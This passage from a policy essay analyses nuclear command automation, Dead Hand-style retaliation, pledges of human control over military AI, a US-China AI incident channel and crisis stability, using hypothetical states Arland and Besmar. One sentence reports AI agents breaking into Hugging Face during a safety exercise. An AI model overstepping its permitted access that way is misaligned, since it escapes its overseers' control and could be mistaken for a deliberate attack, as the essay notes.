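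A pre-delegated order to launch when contact is lost is much safer if it requires a long silence. In 2010 a fault cut off 50 American missiles for 45 minutes, long enough to trigger an order to launch after half an hour of silence, but not an order to wait a day and look for other evidence of a nuclear war. A submarine captain can wait a day, but the crew of an exposed missile may not survive that long, so the states with the strongest reason to pre-delegate are also the least able to do it safely.

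The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack. If it could not contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system. It was therefore closer to automated pre-delegation than to a machine that launches by itself.

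Perimeter could make a crisis safer by giving a Soviet leader less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because he knew that retaliation would follow even if he died. Veterans of the programme later said that this was one of its purposes. But Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could hardly have discouraged an American attack.

North Korea has been more open. Its 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether software or an officer would carry out the strike. In the United States, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the country needs its own dead hand.

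Such a system has to prevent enough attacks to make up for the accidents it might cause. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake in each crisis, it must prevent at least one nuclear attack per 1,000 crises to break even, assuming both disasters are equally bad. A country whose submarines already deter such an attack will find that hard.

### Automation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned that a state might automate its nuclear weapons to get away with aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is usually hard to believe, because the state making it would be destroyed in return. The threat might be more believable if a machine would carry it out and the leaders could no longer change their minds.

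In a survey experiment, British members of parliament and members of the public considered a scenario in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they help Estonia. Both groups found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

The experiment is good evidence that automation could make people take a threat more seriously, but weaker evidence that a government could use it successfully. The respondents learned from the scenario that the system existed, whereas a real British government would have to decide whether Russia had connected it and whether somebody in Moscow could still switch it off. If British leaders believed in the system, they might prefer to sabotage it, which would give Russia a new reason to fear for its command links.

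Under the threshold rule, automated retaliation can discourage a first strike by raising the attacker's expected loss, F. But a state that had already attacked Estonia could use the same machinery to protect itself, by threatening anyone who came to Estonia's aid. Outsiders could not easily tell which purpose a new system was meant to serve.

### What human control means

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares that agreement with a broader understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two presidents agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

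China's account is more general. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The understanding about military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

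Neither government has explained what counts as a major military action or how much a person must do. A commander might approve a whole operation at once or each strike separately. An officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

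Promises of human control mostly reduce the fear that the other side's software will start a war by mistake. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is fairly believable, since few leaders would want to give a machine the power to destroy their own country. For the same reason, it may not change much. It also doesn't affect S, so a president who fears losing the command network within ten minutes still has a motive to launch.

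### Leaving nuclear command alone

A promise not to attack NC3 would deal with that fear more directly. In 2016 Futter proposed that nuclear states discuss a moratorium on cyberattacks against each other's nuclear weapons and command systems. They could begin with easier steps, such as sharing security advice and intelligence about terrorist hackers.

Futter was responding to an American plan to disable enemy missiles before launch, partly by cyberattack. An interceptor can be fired after a missile is in the air, but a cyberattack of this kind would have to happen before launch and would probably need prior access to the enemy's network. The plan was aimed at North Korea and similar states, but Futter expected China and Russia to assume that the United States could use the same methods on them.

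A state that joined a moratorium would give up one of its best tools for destroying an enemy's nuclear missiles in a war. Entanglement would widen the restriction, because satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces would be off limits even in a conventional war. The state that depends more on such satellites would gain most, and its opponent might refuse for that reason. After a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

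None of this would help Besmar, which has no nuclear weapons. A similar promise about conventional command posts would be much harder to get, since disabling headquarters is an ordinary part of war.

### Calling the other side

Washington and Moscow set up their first direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can lower each side's estimate of the chance of attack, but only if the listener has some reason to believe the caller. Arland would deny that it was about to attack whether or not it was. It would be more convincing if it promised to keep its missile lorries in their sheds with the doors open and invited Besmar to look. Besmar would need working satellites to check, so a hotline is most useful before either side starts blinding the other's satellites.

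The line also has to survive, and someone has to answer it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a project called CATALINK to build a more resilient crisis communications system. Getting an answer is a political problem. China cancelled its maritime safety meetings with the US military in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

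Those meetings have resumed. The two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to discuss encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on preventing crises and communicating during them had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

The new channel between the US and China is instead for AI incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September, together with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both the next day. That summer, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents like these entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might mistake the accident for an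 American attack.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff for this. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

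Progress since September has been slow. Bessent said on 10 November that the channel was meant for direct alerts about serious incidents, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

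Even with a well-run channel, governments would have reason to doubt a report of an accident, because a government that had attacked deliberately could make the same claim. But suppose Arland reports at once that its agents have entered Besmar's network and explains how they got in. Besmar can then lock them out. An attacker who wanted to use that access would be very unlikely to give it up, so the details make the warning credible. They would also reveal something about Arland's software, which may be why Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

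### Promises nobody can inspect

Futter noted that it is virtually impossible to prove what cyber capabilities a state has, or how many. If Arland kept a forbidden program on one of 1,000 military computers and inspectors examined 50 of them, they would miss it 95 per cent of the time. Arland could also delete the program before they came and copy it back afterwards.

Rules about human control have the same weakness. A single setting may separate software that recommends a strike from software that orders one, and an operator could change it in seconds. Besmar's inspectors could confirm that an approval button exists, but not that Arland would wait for someone to press it during a war.

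A promise not to break into command networks is even harder to monitor, because victims often cannot trace an intrusion or tell its purpose. They may also hesitate to complain, since showing how they found the intruder would help the next one. A full inspection of Besmar's defences would also show Arland their weaknesses.

States can still make agreements whose violation would be visible, such as promises to give notice of large exercises or keep certain missiles away from a border. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to notify each other of major strategic exercises. Such agreements make it harder to prepare the larger attack that a cyber operation would support, although they do not control software directly.

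### Precautions that look like preparations

Besmar's new command posts would help it survive a surprise attack, but they would also help it survive Arland's reply if Besmar struck first. The earlier calculation left Besmar's F at 40. If the posts reduce F to 20 and S from 160 to 100, Besmar's threshold falls to 20 per cent, which is lower than before it bought them, so Arland would be right to worry.

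A measure favours waiting if it protects Besmar more against a full surprise attack than against the weaker reply of a damaged fleet, and favours striking first if the reverse is true. If the same posts cut S to 60, the threshold would rise to 33 per cent. Practised fallback procedures probably favour waiting, because headquarters is much more likely to go silent in a surprise attack. Kent and Thaler's nationwide missile defence favoured striking first, because it worked best against the few missiles that survived a first strike.

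Drills can cause alarm too. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet aircraft in Eastern Europe went on alert. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. An exercise in fighting without headquarters might look equally suspicious, because a country about to start a war would also want to practise it.

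The timing of a precaution may therefore matter as much as its design. Suppose the new posts raise Arland's threshold for attacking from 25 to 37.5 per cent, and Arland thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Besmar will attack. Arland waits if Besmar opened the posts two years ago, but attacks if Besmar opens them tonight and Arland's suspicion doubles to 40 per cent. Besmar would do better to build the posts in quiet years and move its staff between them every month, so that Arland sees nothing unusual when they move during a crisis.
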